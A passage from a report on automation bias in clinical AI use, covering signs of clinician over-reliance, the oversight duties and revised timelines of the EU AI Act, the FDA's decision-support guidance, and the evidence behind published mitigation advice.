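- first answers that arrive within two or three seconds, especially late in a shift
- a growing share of first answers that match the default, such as "normal"
- first answers that are less accurate than the same clinician's answers without AI
- more clinicians switching to the AI's answer whenever it differs from theirs.

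None of these is proof on its own. An experienced radiologist can recognise an obvious fracture in two seconds. But if the share of first answers given in under three seconds rises from a third in the first month to three-quarters by the sixth, the step has probably stopped working. The department can then limit it to fewer cases or drop it. A minimum time per case would be easy to set, but clinicians might spend it waiting for the button to become active.

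Managers should also avoid setting a target for overriding the AI. Clinicians can meet such a target by rejecting good advice.

The department should repeat the baseline measurement after each major software update, because both the AI's errors and clinicians' trust in it may have changed.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to provide high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them override the output and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, a hospital using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a maximum rate of over-reliance or a minimum time per case.

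These duties do not yet apply. The European Union changed the dates in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The listed uses include emergency patient triage, so triage software that isn't a medical device may face the earlier date.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect public hospitals.

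Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations that develop or use AI must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. A training course may help a hospital meet that duty, but the trial of physicians with 20 hours of training shows that over-reliance can remain a large problem after a course. The same article reports that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write detailed standards for developers. Those standards could specify how to test for automation bias, which Article 14 does not.

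The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal to make the device regulations the main framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote in December 2026 on simplifying those regulations.

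Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that the July amendment already made this kind of change for machinery, but not for medical devices. Machinery is now on a list of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If medical devices joined that list, Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly, and any similar duty would have to come from the device rules.

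### How US guidance treats urgent decisions

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out four criteria that decision-support software must meet to fall outside the rules for medical devices. Software that analyses medical images does not meet the first criterion, so it always remains a device.

The fourth criterion is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review, so this software remains a device under FDA oversight. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but it does intend to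 enforce them for similar software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The 2026 guidance keeps many of the agency's earlier policies on decision-support software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing one conference paper from 2004. Later evidence is less clear. Time pressure increased over-reliance in the alien puzzles, but the pathologists in the countdown experiment changed correct answers to wrong ones equally often with and without time pressure. The rule is still a sensible precaution, since a clinician with no time to check the advice can't catch its errors.

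A bigger weakness for a busy service is that the rule depends on the developer's intended use for the software. Software that suggests treatments for chronic kidney disease is not time-critical under the guidance, even if a doctor opens it with 90 seconds left in an appointment. Exclusion from the device rules therefore does not show that staff will have time to check the software's suggestions. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the recommendations. A department can ask the supplier for any test results and ask whether the participants had a realistic workload.

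### Published advice and the evidence behind it

Casu and Pesapane both advise clinicians to make their own assessment before they see the AI's. Casu, the chief medical officer of a company that sells AI pathology software, calls this only a "plausible" strategy. That is fair, because it reduced over-reliance when people solved puzzles under time pressure, but no published experiment has tested it on clinicians under time pressure.

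*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* also recommends independent reading, and discusses its drawbacks more openly. It cites evidence that showing AI marks only after a first reading finds more cancers but can cause more false alarms and take longer. Showing the marks from the start improved sensitivity and specificity and saved time. These results don't measure how often readers followed the AI's errors, though a department that looked only at them would choose to show the marks from the start.

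The advice on explanations differs more. Casu wants departments to require them, arguing that visible reasoning is harder to accept passively than a single score. The medical students followed wrong advice more often when they saw the AI's reasons, which is evidence against this. Heatmaps appeared to halve over-reliance in Pesapane's own experiment, yet Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing and says it should only prompt another look.

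Casu also writes that careful wording and visible uncertainty can "materially reduce" uncritical acceptance, but cites no study that measured this. The 7% rate from the pathology experiment was a share of all assessments, but Casu describes it as a share of the cases that pathologists had first judged correctly. The rate among those cases must have been higher.

Casu's proposal to train pathologists on cases where the AI is clearly wrong has better support, though that support comes from engineering students in a spacecraft simulation. The training cases would need to include both abnormalities the AI missed and false alarms.

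In arguing for local records, Pesapane cites computer-aided detection, the software that marked mammograms before modern AI. American hospitals adopted it widely, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the assumed benefit. A department that counts its own errors might notice such a failure sooner, but only if it sees enough cases.

Departments could also reduce the time pressure itself. The *Viewpoint* discusses shorter working hours, fewer interruptions and less pressure to work fast, and concludes that such changes are hard to make in some hospitals and have had minimal impact. But that conclusion is about radiology errors in general. Nobody seems to have tested whether a lighter workload makes clinicians less likely to follow wrong AI advice. The comparison of normal and high load described above would help to answer that question.
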